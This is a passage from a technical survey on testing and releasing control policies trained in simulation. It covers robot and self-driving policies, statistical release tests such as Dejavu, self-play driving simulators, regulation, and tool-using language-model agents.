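The methods so far try to make training produce a safe policy. As Tangri and Calliess point out, a guarantee like SPiDR's applies to the training procedure, not to the particular policy it produces or the particular place where that policy will be used. Someone still has to decide whether to release the policy. Testing it by running it on the real machine and counting the accidents exposes people to a policy whose safety is still in doubt.

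### Tests inside a simulator

The cheapest alternative is to test the policy in simulation. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) builds such a test into training. Its program draws random scenarios, each with a starting state and a series of disturbances. If the policy breaks a safety rule in one of them, the program adds that scenario to the training set and trains the policy again. It stops when the policy passes enough new scenarios without a violation.

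A policy that fails in more than 1% of scenarios has less than a 1% chance of passing 459 in a row, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is about 0.0099. So 459 clean runs support the claim that the failure rate is at most 1%, with 99% confidence.

The program starts with a small region of starting states certified mathematically using a simple model of the robot, and it enlarges the region as the policy improves. The final region had 6.14 times the volume of the certified one for a cart balancing a pole and 224 times for a quadrotor. A cart and pole have four state variables and a quadrotor usually has 12, so both factors amount to about 57% more in each direction.

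Curcio and colleagues then ran the policies on physical hardware, with and without added disturbances. Their policies were more robust than both conventional and learned alternatives, and those with larger verified regions worked better on the hardware, which suggests that region size is a useful sign of readiness. But the failure rate applies only to scenarios from the simulator. If the simulator fixes friction at 0.8, the braking car would pass every simulated approach at 17.7 m/s and still crash on a wet road, where friction is lower.

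*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes a more extreme failure. The simulators were neural networks fitted to 10,000 rows of recorded walking, which included no falls. The policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes in these simulators, so all of them would have passed a test there, but they fell in all 80 episodes in a physics engine.

Physics engines can also give misleading accident rates. *MANIGUARD* (2026) tested three policies for a robot arm in simulation and on a physical arm, under 12 matched conditions with 30 runs of each. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for success rates but only 0.09 for safety violation rates, so the simulated violation rates were almost no use for predicting the real ones. Noise may explain some of the low correlation, since 30 runs give only a rough estimate of a violation rate.

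A second simulator can catch some errors, but not those it shares with the training simulator. In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, Gazebo showed incursions that the training simulator had almost completely missed.

### Reweighting the runs of a safe policy

Tangri and Calliess's method, Dejavu, estimates the real cost of a simulator-trained policy, the *candidate*, without running it on the real system. It uses recordings of the *baseline policy*, the safe policy that already runs on that system and that the candidate would replace.

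Suppose a car's baseline policy drives at 12 m/s on 90% of its approaches to an obstacle and at 15 m/s on the other 10%. On 4% of approaches, the road is wet and has a friction coefficient of 0.5. The car then needs 14.7 m to stop from 12 m/s and 22.9 m from 15 m/s. With the obstacle 20 m away, it crashes only when it is driving at 15 m/s on a wet road, which happens about 4 times in 1,000 approaches.

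Suppose a candidate drives at 15 m/s half the time. Its simulator assumes a dry road, so it predicts no collisions. To estimate the real collision rate, engineers can count each recorded fast approach 0.5/0.1 = 5 times and each slow one 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 times. The 4 collisions then count as 20, for a rate of 20/1,000, or 2%. This is correct because the candidate would drive fast on half of its approaches and crash on 4% of those.

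Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. The real road determines what happens after each action, so the method doesn't use the simulator. The weights depend only on the two policies' action probabilities, which engineers can calculate exactly.

When a run has many steps, the weights multiply. At each step, the ratio is

ρ(s, a) = π̃(a | s) / π(a | s),

the probability that the candidate π̃ takes the recorded action, divided by the probability that the baseline π takes it. The cost at step t gets the product of the ratios up to that step, ρ₀:ₜ, since later actions can't have caused it. The estimate from one run of H steps is

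X = Σₜ γᵗ min(ρ₀:ₜ, ρ_max) cₜ.

The cap ρ_max is necessary because the weights are products and can grow quickly. If the candidate is 10% more likely than the baseline to take each of 100 actions, the weight at the end is about 13,800, and one such run could dominate the estimate. Tangri and Calliess capped the weights at about 2.72 in their experiments. They also add an allowance for costs after the recording ends, which is only 0.004 for a run of 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99 and a maximum cost of 1 per step.

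### Betting that the candidate is safe

An estimate below the cost limit could be luck. Suppose the limit is 1% and another candidate drives at 15 m/s on 20% of approaches, so its true collision rate is 0.8%. It is safe, but 1,000 recorded approaches with about four collisions can't show that convincingly.

Dejavu handles this with a *betting confidence sequence*. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the candidate's cost is below the limit. After each recorded run, the gambler's money K changes as follows:

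K ← K × (1 + λ(m − Y)).

Here Y is the run's weighted cost and m is the cost limit, both divided by the largest possible value of X so that Y lies between 0 and 1. The stake λ (unrelated to the earlier multipliers) can depend on previous runs but not on the next one.

For this candidate, the largest weight is 0.2/0.1 = 2, so m is 0.01/2 = 0.005. With a stake of 0.2, the gambler gains 0.1% on each approach without a collision and loses about 20% on each collision. On average, the gambler would break even if the candidate's true rate were exactly 1% and lose money if it were higher.

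By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α in either case. With α = 0.05, Dejavu releases a candidate only once the money reaches 20, so an unsafe candidate has at most a 5% chance of being released.

An ordinary confidence interval assumes that the amount of data was fixed in advance, so checking it repeatedly raises the chance that a candidate passes by luck. Ville's inequality bounds the chance that this ever happens, however many times engineers check, so they can check after every batch of recordings and stop as soon as the candidate passes.

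Even with the best possible stakes, the test would need about 28,000 recorded approaches on average for this candidate, because its collision rate is so close to the limit.

### An error budget for every later release

A company that keeps updating its cars will run many tests. If it tests 20 unsafe candidates and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets released.

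Dejavu instead divides a fixed lifetime budget, α, into shares. Counting from k = 0, each share (an *injection*) is α/((k + 1)(k + 2)). With α = 0.075, the first three are

0.075/2 = 0.0375, 0.075/6 = 0.0125, and 0.075/12 = 0.00625.

Each fraction 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)) equals 1/(k + 1) − 1/(k + 2). In their sum, everything cancels except the first 1 and a last term that shrinks to zero. The injections therefore add up to at most 0.075, however many there are.

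Each baseline policy gets one injection of error budget, which has to cover every candidate tested on its recordings. For the first baseline, half of the 0.0375 goes to the first candidate, so that candidate's betting wealth must reach 1/0.01875, or about 53. If it fails, the next candidate gets 0.009375 and the one after that 0.003125. Later candidates can be tested on the same recordings.

A candidate that passes becomes the new baseline, and the program starts a new set of recordings. The share that the candidate used carries over to the next test. For example, if the first candidate passes, the next one gets 0.01875 plus two-thirds of 0.0125, or about 0.027. The proof still holds because only unsafe releases use up the budget.

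Tangri and Calliess set aside another 0.025 for the chance that the original baseline was unsafe. In total, the probability that any released policy ever exceeds the cost limit is at most 10%. That is high for a car, but the data requirement grows with the logarithm of 1/α, so making the first test ten times as strict increases the requirement by only about 58%.

### What a poor simulator costs

A candidate needs many more test runs to pass when its cost is close to the limit. One of the benchmark tasks has a cost limit of 5, and the largest possible weighted cost of a run is about 272. Even a candidate with no cost needs about 430 runs of 1,000 steps to pass the first test. A candidate with a real cost of 4 is still safe, but it needs at least 2,100 runs on average. Tangri and Calliess allowed 1,024 new runs per test, so this second candidate would probably fail.

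The quality of the simulator matters here because an optimistic one produces candidates whose real cost is close to the limit or above it. Candidates just below the limit need a lot of data to pass, and those above it are unlikely to pass with any amount. The baseline collects all of this data during normal operation, so testing a bad candidate adds no danger.

Tangri and Calliess use the simulation lemma only to estimate how far below the limit a candidate will be. The bound's looseness matters less here because it affects only the forecast of how much data the test will need. Engineers can make a candidate more likely to pass by training it with a stricter cost limit in simulation. But if the simulator is bad enough, no candidate will pass and the system will keep its baseline indefinitely.

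### Three simulated benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess compared Dejavu with three other methods on three sim-to-sim tasks. They deliberately made the training simulators too optimistic. In HalfCheetahVelocity and PointGoal, the motors responded 10–30% more strongly in the test environment than in training, and in PointGoal they also responded one step late. In IcyLake, the success setting for moves was 50% in training and 30–40% in the test.

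| Task | What costs 1 per step | Cost limit | Mean retained mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | Running faster than 3.21 m/s | 5 | 0.80 |
| PointGoal | Entering a hazard | 8 | 0.92 |
| IcyLake | Standing on an icy tile | 1.4 | 0.98 |

Each method had 20 independent training runs on each of the three tasks. Dejavu stayed within its promised failure rate on every task and earned more reward than the other safe methods.

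- *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO) learned directly in the test environment. It earned the most reward, but it often deployed policies that exceeded the cost limit.
- *High-confidence policy improvement* (HCPI) also tests each candidate on recorded data before releasing it. It was safe but hardly improved on its first policy. It needs a fixed amount of data for each test, and its guarantee covers only one test at a time.
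- SPiDR was safe but earned less reward than Dejavu.

The comparison between Dejavu and SPiDR depends partly on what counts as data. Dejavu used an average of 9.6 million steps from the test environment on HalfCheetahVelocity, 8.7 million on PointGoal and 0.8 million on IcyLake. A robot that makes 50 decisions per second would need 53 hours to take 9.6 million steps. SPiDR's total was zero because the count excluded the trials used to choose its penalty weight, which covered up to five settings with three runs each.

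Twenty runs are also too few to confirm a 10% failure rate. If the true rate were 20%, 20 runs would still produce two or fewer failures about one time in five. Confidence in Dejavu's safety therefore has to come mostly from the proof, which relies on an assumption that the experiments did not satisfy.

### When the cap hides danger

The proof assumes that the cap on the weights never takes effect. A tester can check this by averaging the weights at each step. Without a cap, the average is exactly 1, because reweighting moves probability between runs without adding or removing any. The average after capping is the *retained mass*, and a value below 1 means that the cap removed some weight. On HalfCheetahVelocity the retained mass was 0.80, so the cap removed about 20% of the weight.

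The cap reduces the weight of runs that the candidate is much more likely to produce than the baseline. If those runs are costly, the test underestimates the candidate's cost and is too lenient. For example, if the cap removed 20% of a true cost of 6, the estimate would be 4.8, and the candidate could pass a limit of 5.

Tangri and Calliess prove that the missing cost is at most c_max Σₜ γᵗ(1 − ϱₜ), where ϱₜ is the retained mass at step t. If the retained mass were 0.80 at every step, up to 20 units of cost could be missing on HalfCheetahVelocity, four times the limit. The same calculation gives 8 for PointGoal and about 1.3 for IcyLake, almost as much as their limits. The true values are probably lower, since the weights have less time to grow in the early steps, which count most. But with figures this large, the formal guarantee doesn't strictly hold for these experiments. The evidence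 that the released policies were safe comes from measuring their costs separately over hundreds of episodes.

Raising the cap would reduce the problem, but it would also increase the largest possible weighted cost, and the data requirement can grow in proportion. The other option is to keep the candidate closer to the baseline. Dejavu already penalizes the candidate during training when its action probabilities differ greatly from the baseline's, and a stronger penalty would make each release a smaller improvement.

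### What the test needs

Dejavu can only evaluate actions that the baseline sometimes takes. The braking car from earlier always drives at the same speed, so its recordings would give no information about any other speed. A suitable baseline has to vary its behaviour randomly but safely. A car whose baseline never exceeds 15 m/s can't get approval for 17.7 m/s in one step, even on a road that is always dry. It would have to reach that speed through a series of small releases.

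In the two robot tasks, Tangri and Calliess trained the first baseline policy in simulation with a very strict cost limit, then checked it by running it 256 times in the test environment. On a real machine, those would be 256 runs of a policy that nobody had yet shown to be safe. Dejavu is therefore much more useful for replacing a controller with a long safety record than for releasing a first controller.

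Engineers also can't improve the simulator with the current baseline's recordings and then test the resulting candidate on them. The candidate would be fitted to the accidents in that data and would look safer than it is. Engineers would need to collect new recordings or use those of an earlier baseline.

The proof assumes that each run starts fresh and is an independent sample from the same unchanging environment. A walking robot that someone puts back at the start after each trial roughly fits these assumptions, but a car that drives all year doesn't, since a candidate that passes on recordings from July could be unsafe in January. Tangri and Calliess list continuous operation and changing dynamics as problems for future work.

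Even if all these conditions hold, it is difficult to test for very rare accidents. Suppose the limit is one collision per 10,000 runs and each run can include at most one collision. With Dejavu's stakes and the same cap on the weights, a candidate would need more than 200,000 recorded runs without a collision to pass the first test.

### Releasing a policy in stages

If there is no safe baseline to learn from, the new policy eventually has to run on the real machine. Engineers can start with conditions in which a mistake does little harm. For example, they might cap the torque of a robot's motors and raise the cap as the robot builds up a safe record. Testing at low torque doesn't prove that higher torque is safe, but it can reveal many problems before the robot is strong enough to hurt anyone.

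In *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022) add a stage called "Lab" between the simulator and the real world. The Lab is more realistic than the simulator, and safety matters more there. They tested the approach on robots that navigate indoors by camera. One policy learns to do the task, while a backup policy learns only to stay safe. During Lab training, a supervisor replaces the task policy's action with the backup's whenever a safety critic rates the action as unsafe.

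They then use a statistical framework called PAC-Bayes to calculate a lower bound on average performance in new environments. Such bounds generally assume that the new environments come from the same distribution as those in the training sample. A home with glass doors would not meet this assumption if there were none in the Lab.

*SafeAPT* (2022) describes a way to use real trials to choose among many policies trained in simulation. The program starts with each policy's simulated path, safety score and reward. It picks a policy, runs it on the robot and records the real safety and reward. It uses the result to update two statistical models' predictions for the other policies, then picks again. If one policy that turns sharply makes the robot tip over, the program can avoid similar policies without trying them.

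This should find a good policy in far fewer runs than Dejavu needs, since each trial also gives information about similar policies. But the robot has to try policies that are only predicted to be safe. If the models are wrong about the first few, the error is discovered only when the robot has an accident.

### Exploring after release

A released policy can also keep learning on the real machine. According to *Protective Policy Transfer* (2020), existing methods for fine-tuning controllers on real data ignored the robot's safety during the trials. But some earlier researchers had started from a safe but imperfect policy and gradually expanded the conditions in which the robot could operate.

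*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) presents a version called SOOPER. It starts with a conservative policy, which can come from a simulator. On the real system, the agent learns a dynamics model with uncertainty estimates. It uses optimistic predictions to decide what to explore and pessimistic ones to decide when to return to the conservative policy. The researchers prove that the agent stays safe throughout learning and approaches the best possible policy. They also tested it on real hardware.

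SOOPER gives the agent a model of its own that it can correct, which restores some of what it lost when training in the simulator ended. It also removes Dejavu's restriction to small changes between releases. But it depends on having a conservative policy that is actually safe and returning to it early enough. For example, a car exploring at 15 m/s on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.5 needs at least 22.9 m to stop, so if it waits until it sees an obstacle 20 m ahead, no fallback policy can stop it in time.

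## Driving simulators and the behaviour of other people

The obstacle in the braking-car example stays in place however the car drives, but a pedestrian might step back because the car is coming fast, or step out because it has slowed down. A driving simulator therefore has to predict how people respond to the car as well as how the car moves.

Both predictions are part of the dynamics, p. Suppose there are n other road users, and road user i takes action aᵢ with probability πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ), where oᵢ is what that person observes. If f describes the physics, then

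p(s′ | s, a) = Σ f(s′ | s, a, a₁, …, aₙ) × π₁(a₁ | o₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | oₙ),

where the sum covers every combination of the other people's actions. Even with perfect physics, the dynamics are wrong if the simulated people behave unrealistically.

In traffic, errors also add up across the people nearby. If each simulated person acts differently from the real one once in 1,000 steps, and 20 people are nearby, about 2% of steps include at least one wrong action. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, the simulation lemma then allows a gap of 196 between the simulated and real total discounted cost. That total can't exceed 100 anyway, so the lemma provides no useful guarantee here.

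Engineers can measure tyre friction on a test track, but other people's behaviour is harder to measure because it depends partly on how the car drives, and there is no data yet on how people react to a new driving policy.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) lists three common ways to simulate other road users: replaying recordings, writing rules, and fitting models to recorded driving. It uses a fourth, *self-play*, in which copies of the learning policy also control the other road users.

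### Replayed drivers

A driver replayed from a recording is realistic as long as the agent does exactly what the recorded car did. Suppose the agent takes the place of a driver who held a steady 17.7 m/s with another car 15 m behind. Engineers add an obstacle, and the agent brakes at 0.8 g. Nobody braked in the recording, so the replayed car behind keeps going. It closes the gap in 2 seconds and hits the agent at a relative speed of 15 m/s. An agent penalised for such collisions may learn to brake too gently whenever a car is behind it.

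The nuPlan benchmark uses scenes from recorded drives in four cities, and its pedestrians follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes. In four of those collisions, a pedestrian walked into the car while it was stopped or taking evasive action.

A recording can also make a road user appear on top of the agent, if that road user enters the scene late and the agent has left the recorded path by then. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the car maker Xiaomi, describes a simulator that adds a late arrival only if the agent is within 5 m of the recorded car's position and facing roughly the same way. This prevents these collisions, but it probably also leaves emptier roads for agents that drive differently from the recorded driver. For example, an agent that speeds could get 6 m ahead of the recorded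 car and never meet a cyclist who was about to appear.

### Written rules and learned imitators

The usual rule for simulated drivers is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a car's acceleration from its speed v and the gap s to whatever is ahead:

dv/dt = a [ 1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)² ].

Here v₀ is the speed the driver wants, a is the maximum acceleration, s\* is the gap the driver considers safe, and δ is usually 4. On an empty road, the car speeds up until it reaches v₀. If a is 1.5 m/s² and the gap shrinks to half of s\* at speed v₀, the car brakes at 6 m/s².

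Unlike a replayed driver, an IDM driver reacts to the agent, but it does so without delay. If the braking car and the car 15 m behind it are both travelling at 17.7 m/s, the driver behind has 0.85 seconds to react, assuming both cars brake equally hard. A distracted person could easily take longer. An agent trained among IDM drivers may therefore learn that hard braking is always safe, the opposite of what it would learn among replayed drivers.

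The formula also accounts only for the gap ahead. In Waymax, a simulator built on scenes that Waymo's cars recorded, IDM cars follow the paths of recorded drivers and sometimes swerve into the agent. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attributed 55.6% of their policy's collisions there to unavoidable IDM behaviour.

Models fitted to recorded driving can react in more human ways, but they make mistakes that people rarely make. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) reports that the top two entries in a 2024 Waymo challenge collided in 5–6% of scenes and left the road in 6–12%, while the recorded people rarely or never did either. If a policy crashes in a test with these simulated drivers, engineers have to work out whether the policy or a simulated driver caused the crash.

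The recordings limit these models too, because each one shows only a single outcome of a scene.

### Self-play in Gigaflow

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple used no human driving data. Their simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 small worlds at once with up to 150 road users in each. One neural network controls all the road users, and each gets a reward for reaching its destination and penalties for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and uncomfortable driving.

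If every agent had the same rewards, each would learn to expect other drivers like itself. Gigaflow therefore applies a form of domain randomization to the drivers, giving each agent random weights for these rewards, a random size, and random limits on speed and acceleration. Some agents drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against traffic. An agent knows its own settings but not anyone else's, so it has to be ready for different kinds of drivers.

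Up to 5% of agents also occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. The aim is a policy that stays safe without relying on others to cooperate.

Some deliberately unrealistic choices also help. For example, Gigaflow limits red lights to 10 seconds because an agent that discounts future rewards might learn to run longer ones.

The full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under 10 days on one computer with eight graphics cards. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy in three other simulators without further training.

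| Test | Other vehicles | Gigaflow policy | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Rules, with scripted emergencies | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | IDM, following lanes | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | IDM, following recorded paths | 99.16 | 94.3 |

All the scores are out of 100, but each test calculates them differently.

In Waymax, the policy collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues considered it at fault in five. Most of the other collisions involved IDM drivers or scenes that began with the vehicles already touching. These judgments are plausible, but the researchers were assessing their own policy.

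They did not drive a real car, and *CaRL* (2025) describes these results as sim-to-sim transfer. It presents self-play as promising for future attempts at transfer to real roads. Its own policy scored 93.1 on nuPlan with a thousandth of the training data.

High nuPlan scores are also weak evidence that a policy can handle people. Xiaomi found that self-play brought little benefit on nuPlan and attributed this to the benchmark, where interacting more naturally with the IDM drivers doesn't improve the score.

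### Three million kilometres between incidents

Gigaflow's best-known result comes from a separate test in its own simulator, where the policy drove an average of 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, before colliding or leaving the road. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States.

That comparison shows that the policy is extremely reliable among careful copies of itself, but it is weak evidence about real roads. Every other driver in the test was a copy of the same policy with its settings adjusted for safety. The researchers also removed the random disturbances in how vehicles move and made each car perceive itself as 10 cm larger on each side.

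Cornelisse and colleagues trained self-play agents in recorded Waymo scenes. These agents crash about once every 30 minutes, roughly 300,000 times as often as those in the Gigaflow test. The researchers used a much smaller network than Gigaflow's and trained it for one day on a single graphics card.

In 10,000 new scenes, 99.81% of the agents reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. These averages include many parked cars that only had to stay where they were. Each scene lasted only 9 seconds, but about 9% of them had at least one failure. Cornelisse and colleagues designed the agents mainly to act as other drivers in tests of autonomous cars, where fewer accidental crashes would make the results easier to interpret.

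Pedestrians get much less attention than vehicles in self-play. Gigaflow's pedestrians are in effect very small cars, with the same steering model and kinds of reward. Cornelisse and colleagues left out pedestrians and cyclists. In *TerraTransfer++* (2026), the learned policy controls only vehicles, and the simulator places pedestrians and cyclists as part of the scene.

### Rules that only the copies share

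Two drivers who meet at a junction need to agree on who goes first, but either order can be safe. Self-play rewards agents for avoiding collisions with each other, so it can produce an agreement that human drivers don't share.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained Gigaflow-style policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to run them on a real car. They set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road, with the same policy driving both. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way when the car on the side road should have. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one encounter, so there is no evidence that the policy used them.

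A human on the main road would normally expect to go first. The policy might notice that the human isn't slowing down and stop in time. But Sisask and colleagues say one likely reason their policies did worse than Gigaflow's is that they relied too heavily on other drivers' cooperation. In 11% of the 56 Waymax failures they reviewed, the policy's car moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it.

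The policy also treated pedestrians inconsistently. It stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14% of cases, drove behind the pedestrian in 71% and drove in front in 15%. The training pedestrians followed fixed paths, so passing just behind one was safe in simulation, but a real pedestrian might stop or turn back.

One failure came from the simulator's red-light penalty, not from other people's behaviour. The penalty applied when the car crossed a line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the policy learned to drive around it in the oncoming lane.

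*SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play policies may behave unpredictably and be unable to coordinate safely with humans. It tries to prevent this by rewarding agents for driving as a model of human behaviour would. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, add a small amount of human driving data instead. *TerraZero* (2026) objects to an earlier method of this kind because it ties the policy to recorded behaviour and limits what self-play can discover. That objection is reasonable if the goal is performance, but safety is a good reason to keep the policy close to human habits, because the people it will meet have those habits.

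### Simulators for training and for testing

A policy that exploits a simulator's mistake will also pass a test in that simulator, so it matters which simulators developers train in and which they test in.

| Simulator | Use in training | Use in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow | Trains Apple's policy | Runs the 3-million-km test |
| CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax | None for Apple's policy | Provide its benchmark scores |
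| Xiaomi's simulator | Trains a policy that a camera-based one then imitates | Other simulators provide the benchmark scores |
| Waymo World Model | Reported by Bloomberg Government | Described by Waymo as a safety benchmark |

Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model in February, a neural network that generates camera images and laser-scanner readings for simulated drives. It builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. Engineers can describe a scene in words, change the road layout, or control where other road users are and what they do. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way.

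Waymo writes that its driving system masters complex situations in simulation before meeting them on the road, which could refer to training, testing or both. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that the system trains in these generated worlds. Waymo also describes them as a more rigorous safety benchmark.

Waymo describes using its simulator to replay a recorded drive with a different choice, such as driving on instead of yielding, to see if that would have been safe. The answer depends on what the other driver would have done. The recording shows only how that driver behaved when Waymo's car yielded, so the simulator has to generate the driver's response to the new choice. A realistic-looking video of the other driver stopping is not evidence that the real driver would have stopped.

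Some policies trained in simulation do run on real cars. Xiaomi uses the self-play version of its training for real-world deployment, because replayed and rule-based traffic doesn't respond to the car as real drivers do. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) presents a method for running a policy trained in CARLA on a full-size vehicle without further training, but describes such deployments as very limited. Many policies rely on inputs that only a simulator can provide, such as a perfect overhead map of nearby traffic.

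### Measuring agreement with real drives

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge measures how closely simulated road users match recorded ones. A model sees about 1 second of a real scene and simulates the next 8 seconds many times. The score depends on how likely the real behaviour was among the simulated versions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report these results:

| Simulated road users | Realism score |
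|---|---|
| Recorded people | 0.72 |
| Best model in the comparison | 0.66 |
| Gigaflow policy | 0.62 |
| Everyone stands still | 0.50 |
| Everyone continues in a straight line | 0.32 |

Gigaflow's score is impressive for a policy that learned without human data, but behaviour can be unrealistic despite a high overall score. A world in which nobody moves scores 0.50, largely because stationary vehicles rarely collide or leave the road. On the speed component of the score, Gigaflow got 0.26, compared with 0.56 for the recorded people.

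Driving like the recorded person is also different from driving safely. In Waymax, a policy trained to imitate people averaged 2.3 m from the recorded path and collided in 4.6% of scenes. Gigaflow's policy averaged 5.9 m from the path and collided in 0.4%.

Neither measurement gives the sim-to-real gap of a driving policy. Measuring that gap would require matched simulated and real runs, like those Kadian and colleagues did with their small indoor robot. In its announcement, Waymo calls its simulations highly realistic but gives no figure for how well they match real drives.

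Accident rates would be especially hard to compare. To confirm with 95% confidence that a car has at most one incident per 3 million km, engineers would need about 9 million km of real driving without an incident. Near misses and hard braking are more common, so they would provide evidence sooner, but a simulator could reproduce their rates accurately and still give the wrong crash rate.

### What regulators require

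In June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted a regulation for approving automated driving systems, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the regulation requires systems to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must also ensure that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria.

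A companion set of global rules takes a similar approach. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft relies on a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell, rather than on a single performance measure. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the required evidence as virtual, track and real-world tests, plus monitoring after release, so simulation is only one part of the argument.

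Assessors can also run their own tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. A proposed explanation of the regulation, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, would let them do this in simulation if the test is within the simulator's scope and capability. This condition is sensible because a simulator might predict stopping distances well but pedestrians' behaviour badly.

The detailed guidance is unfinished and could be adopted in March 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The guidance will matter a great deal because "credible" could mean anything from matching a few braking tests to predicting how people react.

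For systems that assist a human driver, a UN regulation already has an annex on assessing the credibility of virtual tests. The text is available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The EU's Joint Research Centre has also published technical guidance on assessing virtual test tools.

These requirements apply to simulators that provide test evidence. They would not necessarily stop a manufacturer from training a policy in a crude simulator, as long as the evidence for the policy's safety came from credible tests.

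### A crash in the next lane

Suppose two cars collide in the next lane, and the impact pushes one of them sideways into the agent's path. Crashes are rare in the recordings, so replay is unlikely to include this, and a model fitted to the recordings has almost no real crashes to learn from. The IDM formula cannot produce the sideways motion, because it only changes a car's speed along its path.

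Self-play produces many crashes during training, but Gigaflow only detects them and does not calculate how the impact moves the vehicles. Its vehicles travel along arcs set by their steering, with a sideways acceleration of at most 4 m/s². A car that starts out parallel to its lane therefore needs about 1.3 seconds to move 3.5 m sideways, about one lane width. A car that an impact pushes sideways at 7 m/s covers the same distance in half a second. The braking car can slow down by about 10 m/s in 1.3 seconds, but by only 4 m/s in half a second.

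This is a shared error. Gigaflow randomizes how people drive, but none of its drivers can slide sideways, however aggressive they are.

The policy might still cope, because it observes the position and velocity of nearby vehicles and so could brake for a sliding car even if it had never seen one. In scripted tests, it changed lanes to avoid a car that cut in front of it. But about 20% of its recorded infractions in CARLA involved pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road, so it doesn't handle every sudden movement well.

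In 2025, Cornelisse and colleagues tested their agents on a less dangerous rare event. They took 13 scenes in which every agent had reached its goal without a collision, then moved the goals behind the agents so that the agents had to turn around. Fewer than 2% of vehicles in the training data had done anything similar. The share of agents that reached their goals fell from 100% to 53.5%, and 10% collided.

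After 15 minutes of extra training on those 13 scenes, all the agents reached their goals. The researchers trained and tested on the same scenes, so this doesn't show that the agents could turn around elsewhere. But it suggests that agents need little extra training to learn to handle a rare event once engineers have put it into the simulator.

Generative simulators could make that step easier, since an engineer can describe a car sliding sideways in one sentence and have the simulator generate it. But someone still has to think of that scenario, and the generated car has to slide the way a real one would.

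## Simulated environments for language-model agents

Many newer agents act on things that, unlike a sliding car, do not follow known equations. A *language-model agent* is a large language model that acts by calling software tools, for example to search a database, send an email or delete a file. Each action is a *tool call*, a command with the details filled in, and the next state depends on how the software responds.

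Software is in one way easier to simulate than a physical object such as a tyre, which engineers can only approximate. They can copy a program exactly and let the agent practise on the copy, but they can't copy the people who read the agent's emails or the services that other companies run. For example, an office agent asked to clear unnecessary files can delete anything on a copied file system without harming anybody, but the copy doesn't record which files somebody still needed.

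### Four gaps in software

In June 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed treating the unreliability of these agents as a classical sim-to-real problem. They divide the gap into the same four parts as for robots:

- **Observation:** the agent trains on clean English requests, then receives requests with typos or in other languages.
- **Action:** it trains with clearly different tools, then has to choose among overlapping ones, including some with the right name and a wrong description.
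- **Transition:** its training tools always respond at once, while real ones time out or return half an answer.
- **Reward:** training counts only correct answers, while real tool calls also take time and cost money.

Their most detailed example is an observation gap, with figures from a January 2026 study by Zheng Luo and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of tool calls that were wrong for requests in each language.

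| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 28.5 | 25.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5 | 46.5 | 36.0 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0 | 47.5 | 37.5 | 31.0 |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0 | 40.5 | 24.5 | 19.0 |

When requests were in Chinese instead of English, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5% and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. Often the model understood the request and picked the right tool, but entered a value in Chinese where the software accepted only English.

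These figures count wrong calls rather than harmful ones, and many wrong calls probably fail without doing harm. They also don't isolate the effect of training in a simulator.

Liu and colleagues suggest borrowing remedies from robotics. Engineers could randomize wording and timeouts during training, block unsafe calls before they run, or learn a correction that makes simulated responses more like real ones. The paper proposes these remedies as a research agenda and tests none of them, but it cites a May 2026 paper by Xiaolin Zhou and colleagues that offers a domain-randomized training recipe for tool-using agents.

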